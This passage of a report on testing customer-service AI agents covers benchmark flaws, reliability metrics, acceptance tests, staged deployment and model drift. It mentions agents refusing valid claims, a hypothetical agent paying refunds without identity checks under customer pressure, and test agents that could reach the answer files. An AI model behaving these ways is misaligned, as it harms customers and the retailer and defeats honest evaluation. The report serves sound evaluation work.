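| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

Even Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the eight, earned less than half the available points on the new version. The scores reflect each model's best reasoning setting, so a company using a cheaper setting may get worse results.

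Cognition has a conflict of interest because it ranks its own model, SWE-2, on its own benchmark. However, SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth of the eight models in the benchmark's new version, so there is no sign that Cognition designed that version to favor SWE-2.

A bigger problem is that outsiders cannot check the tasks, which Cognition keeps private so that they do not end up in training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* carries the label "Not enough info". Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in grading errors, but describe it in one place as fewer false positives than SWE-bench Pro and in another as fewer false positives and false negatives than other leading benchmarks. A buyer cannot find out which description is right without seeing the tasks.

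FrontierCode's standard is also not exactly what maintainers accept in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, partly because reviewers found problems in the original. FrontierCode may therefore be stricter than many real projects, which may be good for a company that has to maintain the code for years.

### What public benchmarks are good for

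Public benchmarks are still useful for drawing up a shortlist, since the retailer could not afford to build anything similar just for that. The first FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours of expert work, at 40 hours a task, and a buyer can read the results for free.

Benchmarks also give every candidate the same tasks, so faulty tasks matter less when the differences in score are large. If 16% of tasks are broken, a rise from 20% to 50% is still real progress, but a rise from 75% to 81% may not be. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal in its early days. Leaked answers are harder to correct for because they can help one model more than another.

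Public scores are best used to rule agents out, since a high score is only enough to put an agent on the shortlist. τ-bench's simulated shop has clear rules and reliable tools, so an agent that often fails there will probably not do better with real customers. GPT-4o's 61% on the retail tasks in 2024 was reason enough not to let it issue refunds on its own. Its 35% on the airline tasks was weaker evidence because almost half of those tasks were faulty.

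The retailer can also run τ-bench itself, since the code is public. Running the retail tasks with two models in its own harness removes one of the main reasons published scores do not carry over. However, the tasks have been online since 2024, so some models may have been trained on them.

### Official and shared standards

A recognized standard with a pass mark would spare buyers much of this work. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a program to support industry-developed standards for agents, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity (*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*).

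The launch came with two requests for comment, one on security and one on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. NIST also planned meetings with industry from April and promised guidelines in the following months. The launch text contains no test or pass mark, so a vendor's statement that it supports the initiative doesn't show how often its agent makes mistakes.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organization. It covers processes such as assigning responsibility for a system and handling its risks. Auditors already certify companies against it. But a certified company could still run a refund agent that pays the wrong people, because the standard does not set a maximum error rate for any particular agent.

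*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) is a framework for deciding whether a company's agent is ready to deploy. It rates the agent from level 0 (uncontrolled) to level 4 (assured) in each of 12 areas, including authority, tool safety and behavior when something fails. Under the framework, high-risk areas should reach at least level 3 before the agent goes live.

The retailer's rule that refunds over €200 need approval is at about level 2 if it appears only in a policy document or the agent's prompt. It reaches level 3 when the payment tool enforces it, and level 4 when the retailer also monitors it and can reconstruct each decision.

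CAGE-1 also describes a test scenario in which an agent prepares a $75,000 payment that lacks a required approval. The system should hold the payment, then release it when the tester adds the approval and repeats the request. This checks that the control stops unapproved payments without blocking legitimate work. The retailer could easily run the same test with a €240 refund.

The levels are a kind of pass mark, but they measure controls, not how often the agent is right. An agent that refused one in ten valid refund requests could still reach level 4 on authority and tool safety. Sure also provides no fixed set of tasks, so two companies could give the same agent different ratings. The before-and-after ratings in the examples are illustrations, and Sure reports no trial at a real company.

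### Questions for a vendor who quotes a score

If a vendor tells the retailer that its agent scores 90% on τ-bench, the retailer should ask:

1. Which tasks did you use, and how many? "τ-bench" could mean the retail tasks or the airline tasks, with or without the 24 faulty ones. A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also uses tools, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes.
2. Which version of the model, which harness and which reasoning setting produced the score? Are we buying the same combination?
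3. How often did you run each task, and is 90% the average or the best result? One successful run does not show that the agent will succeed again.
4. Who built the benchmark and who ran it? If you did both, can an outsider repeat the test?
5. Has anyone audited the answer key, and what is the score without the faulty tasks?
6. How did you check for leaked answers, and could the agent look anything up during the test?
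7. Does the grader check the steps or only the outcome? Can we read the conversations, including some that passed?
8. Which mistakes make up the other 10%? Ten unnecessary refusals cost much less than ten payments to the wrong person.
9. Will you let us run the agent on our own past cases, with our rules and a payment system that moves no money?

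## Setting the standard an agent must meet before release

Public benchmarks can help the retailer choose a model, but they cannot show that the finished agent is ready to pay refunds. To check that, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend testing the agent on the company's own data and rules. They work for Thoughtworks, a consultancy that benefits when companies invest in testing, but the advice also follows from how much an agent's score changes between benchmarks.

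An acceptance test is a deployer's own test that an agent must pass before release. It has to measure more than an average success rate, because two agents with the same average can need very different supervision.

### Two agents that are both right 90% of the time

Suppose the retailer runs two refund agents many times on each of the same 100 cases, and both succeed in 90% of their runs overall. The erratic agent succeeds nine times in ten on every case, while the steady agent always succeeds on 90 of the cases and always fails on the other ten.

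A score called pass^k distinguishes an erratic agent from a steady one. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over the tasks. An erratic agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. A steady agent that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^8 of 0.90, and more attempts would not lower it.

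The steady agent is easier to govern because its failures may have something in common. If all ten failed cases involve gift cards, the harness can send gift card orders to an employee. Out of 1,000 requests a day, employees would handle 100 and the agent would get the other 900 right. If employees took any 100 requests from the erratic agent, it would still make about 90 mistakes on the rest. Its mistakes are also harder to fix, because an engineer who changes the prompt and reruns a failed case will probably see it succeed whether or not the change helped.

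But the retailer has to be able to recognize in advance the cases the agent gets wrong. A consistent weakness is also easier to exploit. If the agent always pays when a customer sends a certain kind of forged receipt, fraudsters will soon learn to send one.

Vendors may instead quote pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The erratic agent's pass@8 is above 99.99%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the gap between pass@k and the single-attempt rate as a sign that an agent can do a task but does not do it consistently. Pass@k is useful when a programmer can discard seven bad drafts and keep the eighth, but not for the retailer's agent, because the retailer cannot take back wrong payments.

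To estimate pass^k, a tester runs a task n times and calculates the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents in simulations, gives the example of eight successes in ten runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains only successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but ten runs of one task are too few for that. If the true success rate is 80%, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The estimate becomes useful when averaged over many tasks.

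### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University divided an agent's reliability into four parts, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Part | What it covers | A central formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
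| Robustness | Whether success survives changed conditions | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 1 − the average gap between confidence and accuracy |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

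The consistency formula in the table covers outcomes, while the full consistency score also covers how much the agent's actions and costs vary between runs. The formula gives the erratic agent (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, and the steady agent 1. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate. With only five runs per task, the erratic agent would average about 0.71, because it often succeeds all five times by luck.

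An early version of the study gave a task zero for outcome consistency if any of its runs disagreed. Four readers spotted the error, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page, explains the correction. Scores from the early version are not comparable with the current ones.

To test robustness, the researchers reword the instructions, change the data format, or make tools fail. If the refund agent gets 90% of ordinary requests right and 81% of reworded ones, its robustness to wording is 81/90, or 0.90. A poor agent can also score well on this ratio. One agent on the tracker succeeded on only 27.6% of tasks but scored 1.00 for robustness to tool failures, because the failures did not lower its success rate.

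The predictability formula measures calibration. Suppose the refund agent makes 100 decisions. It reports 95% confidence in 60 of them and gets 54 right (90%), and it reports 70% confidence in the other 40 and gets 20 right (50%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 20 points, which average 11 points when weighted by the number of decisions, so calibration is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89.

A second measure, discrimination, shows whether the agent is more confident when it is right. This matters more than calibration for deciding which cases to send to an employee. In the example, sending the 40 less confident decisions would catch 20 of the 26 mistakes. An agent that reported 74% confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated, since it is right 74% of the time, but its confidence would not help anyone find the mistakes. The Princeton team asked agents for their confidence after they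 had finished, but the retailer would have to ask before the payment.

### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out of this average and treat it as a hard limit, because averaging can hide rare but severe harm.

An agent can have a safety score that looks excellent and still break rules often. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, GPT-5.2 followed all the rules in 94.9% of cases on the benchmark's airline tasks. The average severity of its violations was 0.625, on a scale where a medium violation counts 0.5 and a high one counts 1. Its safety score was therefore 1 − 0.051 × 0.625, or 0.97. At the same violation rate, a refund agent handling 1,000 cases a day would break a rule in about 51 of them.

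Including safety would even have raised GPT-5.2's overall score, from 0.81 to 0.85. The retailer should look at the 51 violations directly and decide which it could never accept.

### What the Princeton study found

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted the 26 airline tasks with sound answer keys and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that can require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers ran every agent on every task five times under the same conditions, then repeated the tasks under changed conditions.

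Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. But recent models were clearly better at matching their confidence to their results, and they broke far fewer rules.

Rewording a request caused agents more problems than a failing tool did, which matters for a refund desk because every customer writes differently. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Consistency also varied widely with the type of work. On Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, it is 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

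The overall reliability score improves slowly partly because of how it is calculated. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even weak agents score high on robustness, and the least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, largely because it failed the same tasks every time. The separate measures are therefore more informative than the overall score.

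The study is also limited because it used only one harness per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge violations. It turned off randomness in word choice where possible, which may make agents look more consistent than they are at normal settings. It did not test Claude Opus 4.8 or any later model, so its results are not direct evidence about the models a company would buy now.

### Does more capability solve the problem?

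Agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability, because some fail on the same tasks every time and others fail unpredictably. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would not need separate reliability tests, since it would also be perfectly consistent, but they argue that current agents are far from that point.

Tests of newer models give mixed evidence. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, 20 times per model. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 467 tasks involving long chains of software requests five times each.

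| Test | Model | Average success | Success in every run | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 19.0 |
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 39.8 |
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 40.8 |
| *APIFlow-Bench*, 5 runs | Leading models | – | Up to 86.1% | 1.8–3.8 |
| *APIFlow-Bench*, 5 runs | GPT-5.4 mini | – | – | 26.3 |

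The results from *APIFlow-Bench* support the objection, since the strongest models' scores barely fell when they had to succeed every time. The business tasks support it less, because Claude Opus 5 was steadier than the weaker models but still failed at least once on more than half of the tasks. The sizes of the drops are not directly comparable, because succeeding in all of twenty runs is harder than succeeding in all of five.

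Claude Opus 5 is much closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on each task, it would have completed 20 runs in a row on only 0.03% of tasks. Many of its failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks, which a company could identify and assign to people.

A newer model is not always better at this work. GPT-6 Astra averaged 58% on the business tasks, while the older GPT-5.4 averaged 65%. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, GPT-6 Astra repeated every success in one category of task. In another category, 11 of the 13 agents got no task right in all three attempts.

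More capable models therefore seem more consistent on work they have mastered, but the retailer cannot know whether a model has mastered refunds until it has tested them repeatedly. A single run could badly mislead the retailer. When *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran each of 87 tasks five times with a Claude Sonnet model, the model completed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time.

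### Building the test from the company's own cases

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability means something only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. The retailer can turn this into a test in six steps:

1. Fix what it is testing. This includes the model version, prompt, tools, permissions and harness, because they affect the result together.
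2. Define failure. Paying the wrong amount is a failure, and so is skipping the identity check, even if the customer turns out to be genuine. Wrongly refusing a valid claim also counts.
3. Collect cases. A random sample of last year's requests shows how the agent handles ordinary work. The retailer adds cases at the edges of its rules, such as an order that arrived 31 days ago, and every serious mistake that its employees or earlier agents have made.
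4. Write the answer key. Two employees decide each case separately, and a supervisor settles disagreements.
5. Build the grader. A program compares the payments and the log of tool calls with the rules. A person or another model reads the emails.
6. Set the standard, then run the test.

The agent must not be able to find the answers to the test. The Princeton team found that its GAIA agents had access to a directory containing the correct answers. Old refund cases carry a similar risk, because the order record may already show whether an employee paid the refund. The retailer has to restore each record to how it looked when the customer wrote.

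Pan and colleagues would count an agent's decision to ask a person as a success when the agent recognizes that it lacks the information to decide. The retailer should do the same but limit how often the agent may ask, because otherwise an agent that sent every request to an employee would get a perfect score.

The standard itself has two parts. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose pass-or-fail "floors" for critical behavior, so that a failed safety floor blocks approval however good the average is. Their work is a draft for comment, without results from companies that have used it, but the principle follows from the same reasoning that keeps safety out of the Princeton average. For the refund agent, the floors would cover:

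- paying without an identity check
- paying more than the customer spent
- sending money to another card
- revealing another customer's data

For everything else, the retailer sets a pass mark. It can base this on how often each employee was wrong, which the answer key also shows. If employees decide 96% of the cases correctly, a pass mark of 97% would require the agent to do slightly better than the people it replaces. The retailer should also compare the costs of the mistakes, since an agent could reach 97% and still make worse mistakes than the employees do.

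### How many runs are enough

An agent that passes a test without violations can still break rules later. If it breaks one in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a true rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is about 5%, so after that many the retailer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

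| Runs without a violation | Highest rate still plausible | What that means at 1,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100 violations a day |
| 300 | About 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

If one violation turns up in the 3,000 runs, the plausible limit rises to 0.16%. To get it back to 0.1%, the retailer would need about 4,740 runs in total without a second violation.

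Repeating a case gives less information than testing a new one. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, 78% of the variation in the Claude Sonnet model's scores came from differences between tasks, and the rest came from differences between runs of the same task. Suppose the retailer runs 60 cases five times each and sees no violation. If the refund agent behaves similarly, those 300 runs carry about as much information as 73 independent ones, and the true violation rate could plausibly be as high as about 4%. The retailer should use many different cases to look for rare violations, and repeat a smaller number to measure consistency.

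Random sampling is an inefficient way to test unusual situations. If 2% of customers press the agent to skip the identity check, a random sample of 300 requests will contain about six such cases. The retailer can instead write 300 test requests in which the customer does this. If the agent checks identity every time, its plausible failure rate on such requests is at most about 1%. The retailer receives about 20 of them a day, so the agent would skip the check no more than once every five days on average. These estimates hold only if the invented customers are as persistent as the real ones.

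A test that allows no mistakes can also reject good agents. An agent that makes an ordinary mistake in one of every 200 refunds, on average, has a 78% chance of failing such a test on 300 refunds. The retailer should therefore fail an agent for any forbidden action but allow a few low-cost mistakes.

Testing alone soon becomes impractical for the most serious harms. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and no company could run enough refund cases to demonstrate a similarly low failure rate. A payment tool that cannot send money to any card other than the one originally charged gives better protection than 30,000 test runs without a failure.

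### The refund agent takes the test

Suppose the retailer writes down the standards below and then tests its agent. A program can check all 3,000 past requests for forbidden actions, but employees need to write answers for only 500 of them. With two employees per case and two minutes per decision, writing the answers takes about 33 hours of employee time.

| Part of the test | Standard | Result |
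|---|---|---|
| 3,000 different past requests, once each | No forbidden action | 0 |
| 500 of those requests, compared with the employees' answers | At least 97% correct | 489 correct (97.8%) |
| 100 of those requests, five times each | At least 90 correct in all five runs | 93 |
| 200 requests in new wording | At least 95% of ordinary accuracy | 97% |
| 200 requests during which the payment tool fails | No double payment | 0 |
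| 40 past mistakes, five times each | Correct every time | 40 |
| 300 customers who press the agent to skip the identity check | No payment without a check | 2 payments |

The agent passes six of the test's seven parts but fails the last, so the retailer does not release it. An average score for the whole test would have hidden the two payments, even though either could have meant granting a stranger's refund request.

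Changing the prompt might reduce such payments, but changing the payment tool is better. The retailer changes the tool so that it blocks any payment without a record of a completed identity check. It then tests the tool directly and runs the agent again with 300 newly written test customers.

Because the 97.8% comes from only 500 cases, the agent's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 96% to 99%, so it might be slightly below the pass mark. The retailer should decide before testing whether the mark applies to the measured score or to the low end of the plausible range. Using the low end is safer for an agent that will work alone, but it requires a better agent or more test cases.

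### From the sandbox to working alone

An agent that passes the test may not be ready to handle every refund by itself. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves the sandbox, and set higher minimums for agents with more autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably 10% of the time may be useful to an employee who checks its work, but unacceptable if no one does.

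The retailer could plan five stages. Assume 750 of the day's 1,000 requests are for up to €50, 220 are for more than €50 and up to €200, and 30 are for more than €200.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Works on copies of orders, with no real money | A named owner and written rules |
| Shadow | Decides live requests without acting on them, while employees handle them as usual | A pass in every part of the acceptance test |
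| Supervised | Pays after an employee approves | 3,000 live requests without an attempt at a forbidden action, and at least 97% correct in a sample of 500 |
| Alone up to €50 | Pays small refunds, which employees sample afterwards | At most four wrong payments in 1,000 audited refunds of this size, and a rehearsed shutdown |
| Alone up to €200 | Also pays medium refunds, after a delay in which an employee can cancel | The same result for 1,000 refunds of between €50 and €200 |

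Refunds over €200 still need approval. The shadow stage tests the agent on current requests, which may differ from last year's. The retailer could collect 3,000 requests in three days, but spreading them over several weeks that include a sale would be better. Employees should decide without seeing the agent's answer, since it could influence them.

If an audit of 1,000 refunds finds four mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.9%. For a simple estimate of the possible daily loss, the retailer can round this to 1% and multiply it by the number of refunds per day and the highest refund amount. This gives 750 × 1% × €50, or €375 a day, for refunds up to €50, and 220 × 1% × €200, or €440 a day, for those between €50 and €200. If the retailer cannot accept losses of that size, it needs more evidence or a lower limit. The calculation leaves out the harm to customers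 whose valid claims the agent refuses, so the audits should include refusals.

Approvals during the supervised stage are weak evidence that the agent was right. Hsu and colleagues would call an agent supervised only if the log shows that reviewers take time and sometimes reject or change a request. If reviewers approve almost everything by reflex, the agent belongs in a more autonomous category, whatever its settings. The retailer should therefore have a second employee do the audits without knowing the first one's decision.

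An agent that works without human approval also needs a safe way to stop. Hsu and colleagues expect such agents to enter a tested safe state when they cannot continue. For the refund agent, this could mean that payments stop, open requests go to employees, and nobody receives an email promising money that the retailer has not sent. The retailer should test this by disconnecting the order database partway through a case.

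The plan should also specify what moves the agent back a stage. For example, one forbidden payment could return it to supervised work until the retailer has found the cause, while a cluster of small errors could lower the limit from €200 to €50. Writing these rules down before the first result arrives protects testers from pressure to explain away a failure when the launch date is close.

An agent that falls short of the standard can also pass by chance if it is tested repeatedly. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. If the retailer adjusts the prompt ten times without improving the agent, and tests each version on 300 cases, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40%. The retailer should therefore record every attempt and, before release, test the chosen version once more on cases that nobody used while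 adjusting it.

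## How a model change can undo earlier test results

The refund agent's test results apply to one combination of model, harness, tools and data. The retailer controls only part of that combination, and the rest can change while the agent is running. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, describe the same problem in banks, which keep a list of their models and record when someone validated each one. If a provider updates a model, that record goes out of date even though nobody at the bank has changed anything.

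### What can change, and who controls it

Behavioral drift is a change over time in how a model or agent behaves, with or without an announced new version. It can start in any of these places:

| What changes | Who controls it | What could happen to the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| The model version | The provider, though the retailer can often choose when to switch | It starts counting the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date |
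| The model behind an unchanged name | The provider, or a cloud company that resells the model | The same, but the retailer's settings look as they did before |
| The servers that run the model | The provider or the cloud company | A fault spoils some answers and leaves others intact |
| Safety filters that block certain requests | The provider | It can no longer send emails that mention a payment card |
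| The harness | The agent vendor or the retailer | A shortened prompt loses the rule about identity checks |
| The tools | Whoever runs each tool | The payment tool starts to expect cents instead of euros |
| The data | The retailer and its customers | A new product line brings claims that the tests never covered |

Renaming an agent's tools can disable a safeguard. In September 2026, Google replaced its Antigravity agent with a version whose built-in tools had new names, and shut the old version down 18 days later. The tool "write_file", for example, became "write_to_file". If a company ran these tools on its own computers and its approval checkpoint looked for the old name, the new agent could have written files without triggering the checkpoint.

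### Pinned versions and retirement dates

A deployer can reduce some of this risk by using a pinned version, a dated release that the provider promises not to change before retiring it. If the deployer uses a general name instead, the provider can switch that name to a newer model. Google, for instance, switched "gemini-flash-latest" to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

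Pinning a version works only until the provider retires it. The notice periods in the table come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the retirement policies of OpenAI and Microsoft, and Google's release notes. Microsoft sells models from OpenAI and other companies through its Foundry service.

| Service | Minimum notice | What happens at retirement | A case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | Requests fail | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on September 30, retired on November 30 |
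| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialized ones, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: notice on October 14, shutdown on January 14, 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days, with the retirement date normally set at 18 months from launch | Standard deployments move to a newer model unless the customer opts out | Two GPT-4o versions became GPT-5.1 on March 31 |
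| Google's Gemini API | Varied in 2026 from none to about 15 weeks | Requests fail or go to a newer model | Gemini 3.7 Flash: requests went to Gemini 3.8 Flash from October 8 |

OpenAI gave customers three months' notice before retiring GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half the minimum in its policy for generally available models. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI's list of retirements gives no reason in this case. A deployer should therefore not plan on having the full notice period it was promised.

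Sixty days is short for an agent that handles money. Suppose the retailer needs two weeks to repeat its acceptance test, four weeks in the shadow stage and two weeks of supervised work. That takes 56 days, which leaves four to fix anything that goes wrong.

Retirement dates also depend on who sells the model. In May, Microsoft planned to retire the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on October 1, 2026, over three months before OpenAI's date. Anthropic warns that Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud service set their own schedules for Claude models. The retailer has to check the dates for the service it uses.

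When a retired model returns an error, the retailer at least knows that its agent has stopped. Automatic rerouting keeps the agent working but replaces the model that the retailer tested. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13 and eight weeks later began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's release notes first mention the switch on the day it took effect. A customer who had specified 3.7 Flash would have got a different model without changing any settings.

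Google Cloud, which serves larger companies, typically returns an error for retired models instead of rerouting requests. Intermediaries may also reroute requests. Databricks, a data platform that resells models, temporarily redirects them to a similar version if a model's maker gives too little notice of a retirement, so that customers get the full transition period. Rerouting is convenient for a chatbot, but an error is usually safer for a refund agent because employees can take over the cases until the retailer has tested a replacement.

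### Evidence that behavior moves

In an early and widely quoted result, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that a computer could run directly fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that year, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that the test did not check whether the code was correct. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, and the test ran the whole reply, including the marks, so good code could count as a failure.

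The figures are therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. But a company whose software ran the replies unedited would have seen most of them fail. Pinning the March release would have helped, because the study compared two dated releases and the March one was still available in June.

Pinning does not protect against faults in the provider's servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025:

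- Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8% of requests from August 5. A routine change in how Anthropic spread the load then made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.
- A wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- A flaw in the software that prepares programs for Google's AI chips sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

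If the misrouting affected cases at the same rate as requests, 0.8%, it would have affected about eight of the retailer's 1,000 daily cases. An employee who checked 40 random cases a day would have seen an affected case about once every three days, and that case might still have ended in the right refund. In the worst hour, the misrouting would have affected about seven of roughly 42 cases. Anthropic's routing tended to send follow-up requests to the same wrong server, so a customer who got one bad answer was likely to get more.

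Anthropic's evaluations missed the routing fault, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the company's engineers could read. Anthropic investigated only after users reported problems, and it corrected the routing on September 4, a month after the fault began.

User complaints alone are weak evidence that a model has gotten worse. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, though one of these faults did degrade Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. OpenAI's Codex team investigated similar complaints that autumn. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found a combination of smaller problems and shifts in behavior, some of which new features had encouraged, rather than a single large fault.

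In spring 2026, Claude Code got worse because of changes to its harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Released | Change | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | April 7 |
| March 26 | After a session had been idle for an hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool | April 10 |
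| April 16 | A new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words | A 3% drop on one evaluation | April 20 |

Companies that called the same models from their own harness were unaffected. Those that had built agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit based on Claude Code, were exposed to the changes even if they had pinned the model.

Testing before release did not prevent this. The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test because it appeared only in sessions left idle. Anthropic had tested the length limit internally for weeks, but found the 3% drop only when it later ran a broader set of evaluations. The retailer could easily miss a similar bug if all its test customers reply within seconds and real ones leave a chat and return later.

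An outside analysis suggests that the agent also shifted from researching code first to editing it first. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo found this shift in 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the analysis, but the symptoms match the causes Anthropic found. For a refund agent, the equivalent would be paying before reading the customer's history. A test that compares only final payments would not detect this.

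In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) looked for such differences between model versions by giving 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They ran each prompt three to five times. The prompts covered login functions, data checks and output in a fixed format that other software can read, such as JSON.

Login and database functions stayed stable, while tasks with a fixed format varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt required Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra layers of data, and some models added explanations to replies that should have contained only code. A payment tool that expects an amount in one place could reject such a reply or, if carelessly written, read the wrong number.

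The study is small, and Chishti and colleagues call it exploratory. They entered the prompts by hand through Claude's website, where they could not see exact version numbers, and they report examples instead of failure rates. Some of the differences are between small and large models, unlike in an ordinary update. They also saw a database function from Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one test the next, and suggest that Anthropic had silently changed something. But chance could explain this equally well, since identical prompts also passed in one run and failed in another.

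### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues (2024, cited by Chishti and colleagues) found that updates can cause negative flips even when the average score improves. Badagi and colleagues similarly warn that a prompt change that helps 90% of cases may harm the other 10%.

Suppose the provider releases a new model, and the retailer runs it on the 500 cases for which employees wrote answers.

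| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 483 | 6 | 489 |
| Old model wrong | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Total | 492 | 8 | 500 |

The score rises from 97.8% to 98.4%, above the retailer's pass mark of 97%. But the new agent fails six of the 500 test cases that the old one passed. At that rate, 1.2%, it would get about 12 requests a day wrong that the old agent handled correctly. If the nine corrected cases were needless refusals, and the six new mistakes are €60 refunds on orders that arrived too long ago to qualify, the higher-scoring model would pay out about €720 a day in error.

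A new model can also fail on different tasks than the old one. Suppose the harness sends gift card orders to employees because the old agent failed on them. If the new agent handles gift card orders but fails on orders with several parcels, employees will keep checking the wrong orders.

Flips can also happen by chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on 20 of the cases and always gives the same result on the others, two test runs of the unchanged agent will produce five negative flips on average, so six flips could be chance. To check, the retailer would need to run those six cases several more times with both models. A case that the old model always gets right and the new one always gets wrong is a real loss.

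### Why a company cannot stand still

A retailer that is happy with its agent might prefer to keep the same model, but providers now replace models quickly. Google made four Gemini 4 models available to developers between October 13 and November 18, 2026. From December 15, requests to the first of them, Argon, will go to the newer Carbon instead, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements. Google gave two weeks' notice of this change.

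If the retailer had begun its 56 days of testing the day Argon came out, its agent would have worked independently for one week before the model changed. Google keeps the price per unit of text the same, but warns that Carbon may reason longer on complex tasks, which can make each request slower and more expensive.

Providers may also reverse earlier assurances about a model's availability. On September 18, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice. On November 2, it announced that it would redirect Gemini 2.5 Pro requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash from December 1. The switch also changed the rules for tool requests, so some customers had to rewrite parts of their harness within a month.

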